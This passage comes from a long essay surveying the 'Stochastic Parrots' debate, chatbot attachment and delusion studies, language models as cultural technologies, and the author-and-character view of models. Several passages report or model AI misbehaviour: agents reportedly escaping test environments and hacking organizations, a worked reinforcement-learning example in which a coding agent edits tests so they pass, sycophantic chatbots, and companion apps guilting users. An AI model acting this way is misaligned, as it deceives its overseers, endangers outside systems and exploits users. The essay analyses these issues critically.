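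Moore and colleagues sought out people who had been harmed, so their percentages describe what a delusional spiral is like but can't show how common it is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by a support group, and at least 14 deaths linked to the serious cases. Newer models have improved. Clinicians working with OpenAI found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. But when *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots with transcripts from 18 affected users, the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of these spirals.

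An experiment in Britain came closest to testing the warning about imputed minds. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting this direction in varying amounts. They then randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

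On a 100-point scale of how conscious AI seems, people who had talked to the warm versions rated it 11 points higher than those who had talked to the cold ones. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. This difference in belief did not appear after a single conversation. The warm versions made people sadder when their conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in the future. After the month, their users' emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

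This supports Bender and colleagues' main point that conversational text leads people to see a mind behind it. It fits less well with their remark that coherence is in the eye of the beholder, because the participants were ordinary people assigned at random, and what they saw depended on how warm the researchers had made the model. Attachment was strongest at 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unaltered Llama and 1 is the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. They suggest that developers push models toward warmth by training them on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

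A chatbot's habit of agreeing with people may also harm users who don't believe it has a mind. The paper on sycophantic chatbots reports that even an "ideal Bayesian", someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, can spiral into delusion. If so, a company can't blame only gullible users.

Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants still did not believe that AI is conscious, and on average they saw their own AI as more of a tool than a friend. So people can become attached to something they consider a machine. Knowing that ELIZA was a program did not protect Weizenbaum's secretary, and telling users that a chatbot is a stochastic parrot will probably not protect them either. Designing chatbots to encourage less attachment may do more.

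Some harm may not depend on users attributing a mind to AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users, assigned at random, to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. Yet 84% of all participants used AI mostly to get work done. Without it, they asked other people for help. A man who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet has one fewer conversation that day, even though he hasn't mistaken ChatGPT for a colleague.

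Studies that only follow users are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), an experiment with 981 people, Fang, Liu and colleagues found that those who spent more time each day with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned voice or text at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, and those who were becoming lonely may have talked more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being about a year later. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

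Some evidence also contradicts the more alarming descriptions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reported that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but no proof of attachment in the psychologist's sense or of a distinct addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a three-week trial in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. But it also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or similar tactics when a user tried to say goodbye.

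Bender and colleagues therefore identified a cause of harm better than the harm itself. They correctly expected people to take machine text for someone's words, but the dangers they derived from this were stereotypes, extremist recruitment and mistranslation. They did not mention loneliness, romance or delusion, and Weizenbaum's 1976 warning was more exact about those.

### What the list left out

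All the dangers that Bender and colleagues saw in fluent text depend on a reader who believes it, passes it on or acts on it. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). That kind of harm can occur even if nobody mistakes the agent for a person or reads what it writes. A watermark would not prevent it, and a well-documented dataset could prevent it only if someone noticed in the documentation what the model was likely to learn.

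"Stochastic Parrots" can't fairly be faulted for this, because it was about the models of 2021, which only produced text unless a programmer connected them to something else. But people kept calling language models stochastic parrots after developers had given them tools, and the phrase suggests a system that doesn't need strong containment.

### The pause letter

The quarrel with AI safety became public in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time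 to write shared safety rules. More than 2,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support.

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a few recommendations in the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, such as watermarking, but rejected the rest of its outlook. They blamed *longtermism*, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI is already doing: companies exploit workers and take people's data, synthetic media spread, and power collects in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a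 privilege that some of us don't have".

Part of their case was that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to trust systems such as ChatGPT uncritically and shift responsibility from the builders to the machine. Anyone who reports that a model broke into a company's network without saying who built the model and who set up its test leaves out the people who could be held to account. In this respect, the concern with accountability in "Stochastic Parrots" applies to agents as well as it did to text.

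The charge of distraction is weaker. It holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another, and Gebru and colleagues gave no evidence of this beyond the favorable press the letter received. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the current harms, including the spread of synthetic media, but they had just praised it for recommending watermarking, which is a response to synthetic media. And some dangers that seemed distant in 2023 were present by the summer of 2026.

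Safety researchers complained in return that calling a model a parrot breeds complacency. An evaluator who takes the phrase literally may not bother to test for dangerous abilities, and a legislator who does will see no reason to require such tests. But "Stochastic Parrots" had "Dangers" in its title and called for regulation while most of the industry was celebrating. The complaint applies better to the metaphor than to the paper, since people who hear that a machine is only a parrot may well feel reassured.

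The letter proposed a six-month delay, but "Stochastic Parrots" had gone further by considering what would happen if the field backed away from ever larger models altogether. In their 2023 statement, Bender and colleagues objected to treating the race as settled, with "how fast to run" as the only choice left.

### Shared measures without a truce

The quarrel had not ended by late 2026. Roytburg and Miller had written their study of the divide to encourage more joint work, but by then Bender had turned to firm resistance to AI. The two sides have converged somewhat on particular problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for serious dangers, took part in Kirk and colleagues' study of friendly chatbots. The study's main tool, the adjustable direction inside the model, came from research on the inner workings of neural networks, a field that alignment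 researchers had done much to develop. Agnew, who is thanked in "Stochastic Parrots" for the example about filtered words, co-wrote the study of delusional spirals. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models.

The two programs often need the same thing for different reasons. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data so that outsiders can find stolen work and prejudice in it. An alignment researcher would want the same disclosure to find out whether a model that schemes in a test was trained on stories about scheming machines. A law that made companies responsible for what their products do would cover both a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or show romantic interest in users. This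 follows from the "bright line" of 2021 and should also appeal to anyone who worries that a capable system could use affection to manipulate the people in charge of it.

The risks listed in "Stochastic Parrots" overlap only partly with those that AI safety researchers study. Low pay for data labelers and data centers' electricity use would still be problems if every model followed instructions perfectly. The 2021 list includes nothing comparable to containing an agent during a test, or checking whether it behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. These measures require engineers to assume that a model may be more capable than it appears. Bender and colleagues had mostly warned against overestimating models, and a company testing a new one has to allow for both errors.

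## Language models as models of culture, 2021 to 2026

Ted Underwood, who teaches English and information science at the University of Illinois, agreed with Bender and colleagues that language models were dangerous but disagreed about why. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities had asked him and two other humanists to write papers for its October 26, 2021, roundtable on "Stochastic Parrots." In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, he argued that people who assume the models have no access to meaning will find it hard to see what the models do to society.

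### Meaning that nobody intended

Bender and colleagues had treated meaning as something one person intends to convey to another. Underwood replied that this definition is of little use to historians, who rarely have access to anyone's mind and work mostly with texts and other traces. They find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs, ruins and political trends, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. Even when a book has an author, scholars who disagree about its meaning often argue less about the author's plan than about books published a century earlier or later. Underwood cited Barthes in a footnote here, so his description of language models shows a trace of literary theory.

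If collective patterns have meaning, a system that learns the patterns can reproduce some of that meaning. Underwood's example was CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. In 2021 amateur artists connected CLIP to image generators and found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a prompt produced pictures in a consistent, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and people had put its name in the captions of many screenshots. Nobody planned this effect, and it is unrelated to the dictionary definition of "unreal".

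Underwood granted that language models did not yet represent their own purposes or another person's state of mind. He thought historians and artists didn't need them to, since they wanted to study or remix a style rather than talk to someone. They could even use the models' biases. A historian could train a separate model on each newspaper or decade and compare the prejudices. A company that puts a model into a search engine has a harder job, because one model has to satisfy everybody.

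The same description led Underwood to a different list of dangers, because if a model represents shared habits, people can use it to change them. He called the reinforcement of existing biases "the mildest possible example" and compared language models to movable type, whose consequences included centuries of religious war. He wrote that deepfakes could create "new hermetically sealed subcultures and beliefs that are impossible to contest". When Princeton's journal Startwords published the paper, Underwood changed "impossible" to "difficult".

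He also thought critics liked to say that the models were dangerous only because they didn't work, perhaps because this let them avoid crediting the models with any ability. He thought this hard line kept them from imagining what people might do with models that worked. The complaint is a little unfair to Bender and colleagues, who had warned that extremists could fill a message board with machine-written posts.

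So far his forecast has come true on a small scale. Each delusional spiral that Moore and colleagues found in chat logs resembles a sealed subculture with one human member, although the spirals came from conversations, not deepfakes. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell said new cults and "home baked religions" were very likely. But he also reported that the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay had not seen the AI-driven disasters for democracy that many people had predicted.

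### Libraries, markets and chatbots

Farrell had by then helped to bring a similar idea to a much larger audience. In March 2025 he published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in *Science* with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argued that the debate about whether large models are intelligent agents "is fundamentally misconceived". They classed the models with writing, print and libraries as *cultural technologies*, which let people use what other people have learned. Underwood later called their account a somewhat more positive response to the models than "parrots".

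Gopnik had proposed the idea earlier with two other psychologists, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They reasoned that a child learns by trying things out, while a language model has only a summary of what others wrote down. Children did better than models at discovering new causal relationships, and the psychologists concluded that models pass knowledge on but are poor at adding to it. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 count against that conclusion, at least in mathematics, where checking an idea doesn't require physical experiments.

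Farrell and colleagues added that large models are also *social technologies*, like markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes what thousands of producers and buyers know, so none of them has to understand the whole economy. Such summaries are lossy, so nobody can recover the full detail from them. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key numbers and paid little attention to the housing market. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application similarly draws on thousands of earlier applicants' letters and on the judgments of the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

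Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explained that training pushes a model to reproduce the distribution of its texts. One can see why from the loss. If p(x) is how often a continuation x really occurs in some setting, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

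The first term on the right depends only on the texts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A perfect model would therefore produce each passage as often as people do. Real models have to treat some different settings alike, and the resulting errors are unevenly distributed.

Suppose that 95% of the texts about evening meals come from places where people call the meal "tea" 10% of the time, and 5% come from a community that calls it "tea" 80% of the time (the numbers are invented). A model that can't tell the two apart does best by giving "tea" a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135. This adds about 0.006 to the average loss on the majority's texts and 1.13 on the minority's, nearly 200 times as much. If the software around the model always picks the most likely word, "tea" never appears.

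Farrell and colleagues expected this pattern in general, with models most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. They worried that this might make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber had feared bureaucracy would. They could also imagine the reverse, with people building many models that have different perspectives and having them debate one another. People tempered print with editors, peer review and libel law, and markets with deposit insurance, but only after long political effort.

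There is good evidence that large language models give more uniform answers than people do. *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, by Nelson and Einhorn, reviewed studies in which researchers asked models to answer survey questions as members of particular groups. The answers varied less than real people's. Nelson, a sociologist, had earlier trained word vectors on nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. In those vectors, both Black and White women were closer to words for the home than men were, but Black women were closer to words for the economy and White women to words for high culture. Nelson knew whose texts had gone into the vectors, so they showed how one society looked from inside. A model trained on much of the web isn't tied to one society in this way, and Nelson and Einhorn ask, "can a model that has encoded everyone's culture still represent anyone's?"

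Nelson and Einhorn's question is a problem for Underwood's hope of using models to compare perspectives. They discuss a hypothesis that capable models converge on the same internal picture of the world whatever their training texts. If that is right, larger models would make the problem worse. One possible remedy is to adjust a model's internal activity towards a particular perspective. Nelson and Einhorn tried this with a feature for cats in one of Google's Gemma models. A moderate setting produced a coherent cat's point of view, but a higher one produced nonsense. A nineteenth-century abolitionist's view of the world is much more complicated than a cat feature, so it may be harder to produce this way.

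A language model's most likely answer can also mislead people about facts. Farrell reports two scholars' suggestion that people judge a claim partly by whether the speaker seems to be trying to deceive them and partly by whether it sounds plausible. A language model has no intention to deceive, and its errors sound plausible because it predicts what someone would say. People may therefore accept its errors more readily than a liar's false claims.

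### Language as a system apart from thought

Leif Weatherby went further than Underwood in *Language Machines* (2025), the fullest attempt by a literary scholar to explain large language models. Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, summarized his case in an interview with Robin Manley for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*. He starts from Saussure's view that a word gets its meaning from its place in the system of a language. Developers compress enormous amounts of text into a matrix of relations between tokens, and the resulting model produces fluent language without access to the things the words refer to. Weatherby concludes that language can work as a system without the thinking that normally accompanies it in people. On this view, we can learn about language and culture from a language model, but little about intelligence.

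Weatherby also uses Jakobson's idea of the *poetic function*, language's concern with how the parts of a message fit together. In most conversation, reference matters more. Someone giving directions to the station cares more about where the station is than about how the sentence sounds. Weatherby thinks that language models reverse this priority, which would explain why they are better at capturing a style than at reporting facts. For example, a made-up journal citation can have a likely title and a suitable year even though the article doesn't exist.

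As evidence that the models have captured language "along its most essential axis", he says that nobody can reliably tell their writing from a person's. Dentella and colleagues' measurements of ChatGPT's style count against this. Even if the models' writing matched people's perfectly, that would not prove that both have the same underlying structure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gets the same sums right as a schoolchild but uses a different method.

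The subtitle of Leif Weatherby's book, *Cultural AI and the End of Remainder Humanism*, refers to the habit of saying that machines can do something, "but we can do it better or more truly". People who argue this way have to redraw the distinction between humans and machines whenever a machine improves. Weatherby accuses Chomsky of this for treating language as really a matter of cognition. He also accuses Bender, who he says retreated to the speaker's intent after ChatGPT appeared. The dates don't support the accusation against Bender, because she and Koller had already made communicative intent central to their definition of meaning in July 2020. The accusation better fits her later remark that comparing people with models devalues what it means to be human.

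Weatherby brings the same charge against people who worry about superintelligence. He says they accept that machines are superior at nearly everything and then ask how to defend what little remains. He dismisses their subject as "an event that is not occurring" and their mathematics as utterly incorrect, though in the interview he doesn't say which mathematics. But people can worry about superintelligence without drawing a line between humans and machines. Someone could believe that a machine will one day do everything a person can, and for that reason want to know what it will do.

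He says little about post-training. In the interview he describes a model as a slice through the recent state of written language, to which companies have added "non-linguistic intensions like 'safety'" that fit poorly with the rest. He traces the practice of not letting models learn from their conversations to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to deny the Holocaust within hours of its release. For a theorist of language, the post-training additions are a distraction from the underlying system, but alignment researchers have to study them because they determine much of what an assistant will do when someone asks it for help with a crime.

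In *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025), the literary scholar Kirschenbaum called Weatherby's book rich, dense and "frankly difficult", and admired it for treating language models as language. He objected that it ignores aphasia and other disorders of speech. These disorders are relevant because a patient who has lost words but can still reason would show how far human thought can work without language. He also pointed out that Weatherby writes about language in general but seems to assume Indo-European languages, and takes examples only from English and German. Weatherby's theory is that the whole language system determines meaning, so it should be tested on more than one language family.

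The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, who blogs as deontologistics, had waited ten years for someone to write such a book and disagreed with it more deeply. He objects to some of its scholarship. He argues that Weatherby equates meaning with reference in Gottlob Frege's philosophy, when Frege's notion of sense is closer to meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand one phrase without the other. He also argues that Weatherby does not consistently distinguish computation from mathematics, and uses Gödel's theorems, which are about what a formal system can prove, as if they described computation in general.

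Wolfendale mainly objects that Weatherby neglects inference. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees a red object. The parrot is reliable, but it doesn't know that a red thing is colored or that it isn't green. Wolfendale thinks that grasping a word means knowing what follows from it. Unlike the words of Bender and Koller's octopus, the parrot's words are connected to things in the world, but the parrot still doesn't understand the words.

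Wolfendale then distinguishes what a word implies from what it suggests. "That's strange" and "that's queer" can support the same conclusions, but the second has associations that may lead a conversation elsewhere. A language model learns implications and associations together, and Wolfendale thinks this is why early models were better at style than at logic. He suggests that step-by-step reasoning, and reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, separate the implications from the associations. If he is right, Weatherby described an early stage of systems that are moving towards thought, and theorists who set cognition aside will miss the change.

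### Writing as people wrote in 1914

If a language model is a record of a culture, it should be possible to recover a past culture from one. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this with passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. They gave each passage to GPT-4o, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small GPT-2-type model with 774 million parameters, trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. A third model, trained to estimate publication dates, then dated all the continuations.

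Underwood and colleagues compared the estimated dates with those for the real books, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. With one period example to imitate, GPT-4o scored 0.310, and its estimated dates peaked in the present century. With twenty examples, it scored 0.350. Further training worked much better than prompting. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after training on about 2,000 examples from the period.

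A program that estimates a text's date may detect only its style, so the researchers also used human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as Alsace, which was then German, and beriberi, which many blamed on a fungus. They turned these into questions, trained GPT-4o-mini on the answers, and tested it only on questions it had not seen. Three experts then judged whether each model's answers could have come from a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o, and 80% from the trained GPT-4o-mini. But the experts found the task hard and agreed with one another only 79% of the time, though chance would have produced agreement more than half the time.

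The last test was easier to interpret. New experts saw four unlabeled answers to each question, one of them real, and picked the one they thought was real:

| Source of the answer | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini with period training | 30% |
| Real prose from 1905 to 1914 | 56% |

If the experts had been unable to tell the difference, they would have picked each source about 25% of the time. The specially trained model, which cost $29.50 to train, fooled them fairly often, but they still picked the real passage almost twice as often as the model's. The human tests did not include GPT-1914, which contains nothing from after 1914 but often produced incoherent continuations.

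Part of this result is already out of date. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A typical question asks for an answer that an Indian nationalist historian might have given in 1922. When they prompted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write in the style of a given year, their program for estimating a text's date was usually off by no more than four years. On the hardest tasks, which require a model to write a suitable passage, GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the slightly newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where real answers average 90. The newest models still exaggerate the past, writing characters who say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have and women who are too pious.

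The study also included Talkie-1930, which is much larger than GPT-1914. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), its makers trained its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. They avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts. Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that each open model gave to the real answers, and Talkie did best. When they asked it to write its own answers, its best version scored only 32.9 on the hardest tasks.

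So "a model of culture" can mean a record of what people in a period were likely to write, or a system that can produce one convincing example. Talkie is better in the first sense, and GPT-6 Astra is far better in the second. Underwood and colleagues think reasoning may explain the recent progress, since the reasoning models could usually identify their own weak answers when shown them beside real ones. They suggest the first plausible historical chatbots may come from more reflection, not from a lack of knowledge about the present. This fits Wolfendale's account better than Weatherby's, because it suggests that something like thinking improves even a model's imitation of a culture.

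Other groups have also trained language models on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Meta used for Llama 3. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. However, a cutoff date does not guarantee that a model's answers reflect a single point of view. Nelson and Einhorn questioned Talkie and found that its answers often reflected views from the late nineteenth century rather than from 1930.

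The 2025 study also proposed a way to find out how much the "New Woman" novels of the 1890s changed attitudes to marriage: train models with and without those novels and compare their answers. An alignment researcher could use the same method to test how stories about machines that turn on their makers affect a model's answers.

### When a model is rewarded for results

People who see a language model as a record of culture have good reason to look for stereotypes, missing minorities and uniform prose, and researchers have found all three. It is harder to say what they should expect from a model that developers have trained to achieve a goal. Shalizi noted in a footnote that people can deliberately make a model depart from the distribution of its training texts, and that this is partly the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He wrote of "tilting" the distribution and was mostly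 interested in what artists could do with it.

The word is mathematically apt. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward R(y) for an answer y and pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities p(y). If β is the strength of the penalty, the best it can do is to give each answer the probability

p(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose developers train a coding agent on a hard problem and give it a reward of 1 whenever the software's tests pass, and 0 otherwise. With β at 0.2 and invented starting figures, the result is:

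| What the agent does | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Edits the tests so that they pass | 1% | 56.6% |
| Fails | 98.9% | 37.7% |

The agent edits the tests ten times as often as it solves the problem, just as it did at the start. The record therefore still explains which tricks the agent can use, but no longer how often it uses them, because behavior that was rare in human writing has become usual for the agent.

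Farrell and colleagues have replies to this. They counted the people who rate a model's answers as one more group whose judgment the model passes on. That is reasonable for a cover letter, but in the coding example a computer gives the reward, and no person has approved of the trick. They also granted that an artificial system could in principle form its own goals and test its beliefs against the world. But they called such systems hypothetical and separate from large models, which they said would not become agents with more data and computing power.

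Shalizi's post put it more bluntly, saying that large models lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one, and that they are not planning systems "or anything of that sort". He added that fearing they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogs going feral. But an experiment with rhymes that Lindsey and colleagues published that same spring showed a model choosing a word in advance and building a line towards it, which is planning on a small scale.

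The defenders' fullest answer was Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology* (May 2026), which called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argued that an optimizer adjusts a model's parameters during training, but the finished model does not optimize anything. They also cited research in which models became less coherent, or "hot messes", the longer they reasoned, which would make them unlikely to carry out elaborate schemes.

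The distinction between the training and the model is correct, but it offers less reassurance than it seems to. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without searching for the best temperature. Similarly, the trained agent in the table edits the tests more than half the time, and it needs no inner optimizer to do so. Two months after Farrell and Shalizi's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Those organizations needed protection whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

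In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell had compared language models to the oral epics that the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers assembled their long songs from stock phrases and scenes as they performed, rather than reciting them from memory, and shortened them if the audience grew restless. Farrell thinks a model is like the tradition the singers drew on, not a singer, so there is "no valid room for wondering about LLMs' motives". That may be sound advice for a reader of machine-written stories, but an engineer whose agent has deleted a customer's files needs to know what the agent was trying to achieve, or at least when it would do the same again.

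Farrell and Shalizi's essay is mostly about bureaucracy, which would have given them a better comparison. They stress that bureaucracies and markets have no intentions but can still seem monstrous to the people they hurt. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi use this example to show how official information creates blind spots. The coding agent does something similar when it improves the number it is judged by without solving the problem. Comparing an AI agent to a province with a quota gives people a reason to expect false reports and check the work itself, which comparing it to a card catalog does not.

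## How alignment researchers came to speak of authors and characters, 2020 to 2026

Farrell and Shalizi were arguing with people who expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own, an expectation older than large language models. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the other founders of alignment research had no powerful AI to study in the 2000s, so they reasoned about an imaginary machine that was very capable and had a fixed goal. Almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also discussed oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools that do one job.

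GPT-3 fit none of these descriptions well. It could write a smuggler's plan as readily as a customs officer's report, which is odd for a machine with one goal. It was a poor oracle because it gave false answers whenever they were the likelier continuation, and a poor genie because it might follow a request with another request instead of carrying it out. Over the next five years, many alignment researchers came to prefer a description in which the model resembles an author and the assistant is one of its characters.

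### A chameleon with many voices

Philosophers sketched the idea first. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected nine short reactions to the model in July 2020. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or to an engine that could drive them. He suggested that questions about agency and consciousness should perhaps be asked about the systems it drives.

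Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, gave an example. GPT-3 continued in the voice of whichever speaker the prompt introduced, praising science as Sarah, who likes it, and criticizing it as Bob, who thinks it is nonsense. Askell explained that the model had no identity or beliefs that lasted from one prompt to the next, because many different people had written the text it learned from.

Henry Shevlin had GPT-3 produce a mock interview with the novelist Terry Pratchett, who had died a few years earlier. Within minutes the character was begging for help and saying it was scared. Shevlin was sure it had no mind, but he still felt a twinge of obligation to comfort it.

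In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell turned the idea of many voices into advice for writing prompts. They warned against picturing one person continuing the text, because GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person could continue it. An ambiguous prompt therefore leads to continuations that no single writer would have produced. They called this a "superposition of authors", after the physicists' word for a system in several states at once. On this view, a good prompt rules out unwanted authors.

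Reynolds and McDonell thought that if a student asked GPT-3 to explain things simply and point out her mistakes, it might write a comic dialogue in which the speaker always says she is wrong and grows increasingly exasperated. They expected better results from a scene between a student and a teacher, which already implies patience and correction. They also tested a prompt in which a "masterful French translator" translates a phrase "flawlessly". On one version of GPT-3, this prompt scored 32.9 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. OpenAI's plain prompt scored 18.7, and its prompt with ten sample translations scored 27.9. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that GPT-3 had used the samples mostly to identify the task, not to learn French.

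Another of their prompts was a story about a machine that names the person best qualified to answer a question. When the question was how to align advanced AI, the machine named Elon Musk. His was presumably the most likely name to appear in such a story, whether or not he was the best qualified person.

That same month, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described a writing tool that displays many continuations of a story as branches of a tree. They pointed out that a story leaves open both what will happen next and some of what is already true, such as whether the hero's mysterious mentor is good or evil. In some of GPT-3's continuations the mentor will be good, and in others evil. Similarly, a prompt that introduces a helpful assistant leaves open whether the assistant is sincere.

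### The sum over authors

Probability theory can express the idea in one line. If c is the prompt, x a possible continuation and a a possible author, then

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) × p(x | a, c)

The sum runs over all the authors who might have written the prompt. Each contributes the probability that he or she would go on with x, multiplied by a weight, and Bayes' rule gives the weight:

p(a | c) = p(a) × p(c | a) / p(c)

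An author therefore gets a lot of weight if such authors are common in the training text and were likely to write this prompt. In the blue-sky example, a page of insults gives a lot of weight to people who answer "Google it".

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a made-up encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one list of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. Andreas generated 10,000 unattributed articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them.

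Suppose the two lists are equally long and share no statements, and an article opens with a statement from A's list. Type A authors always write such statements, type O authors write them half the time, and type B authors never do. The weights become 2/3 for A, 1/3 for O and 0 for B, so the next statement comes from A's list with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After five statements from A's list, the weight on A is 32/33.

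On the same assumptions, someone who guessed the most likely type of author after five statements would be right about 98% of the time, and wrong only when an O author took all five from one list. Andreas trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity at the fifth token, and it identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If each statement was one token, the network had picked up nearly all the available information about the type of author, though its training included no explicit information about authors. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A's articles, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

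The network as a whole had no beliefs. Of the articles it produced without a prompt, 31% fitted type A, 33% type B and 36% only type O. Andreas therefore agreed with Bender and colleagues that a language model as a whole is not an agent with communicative intent. But he disagreed with Bender and Koller's earlier claim that text alone can't teach a system how expressions relate to intents. He argued that people write with intentions, so predicting their texts well requires working out what those intentions probably were.

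Andreas found signs of this in real models too. A network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single artificial neuron that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable. When the researchers fixed the neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote praise or complaints. In another study, researchers asked a language model questions to which the most common answer on the web is wrong. It answered truthfully about 38% of the time. This figure fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories and rose to 58% when the prompt credited the answers to a careful Professor Smith. The method has limits, since the model still got 42% of the answers wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

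The blogger Cleo Nardo later pointed out that the formula lets one divide the same probabilities among authors in many ways. Someone could sort the people in the forum quarrel by age, mood or nationality and get identical predictions. So the formula alone can't show that a model contains these authors rather than others. Showing that takes evidence from inside the model, such as the results from Andreas's classifier.

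### Simulators and simulacra

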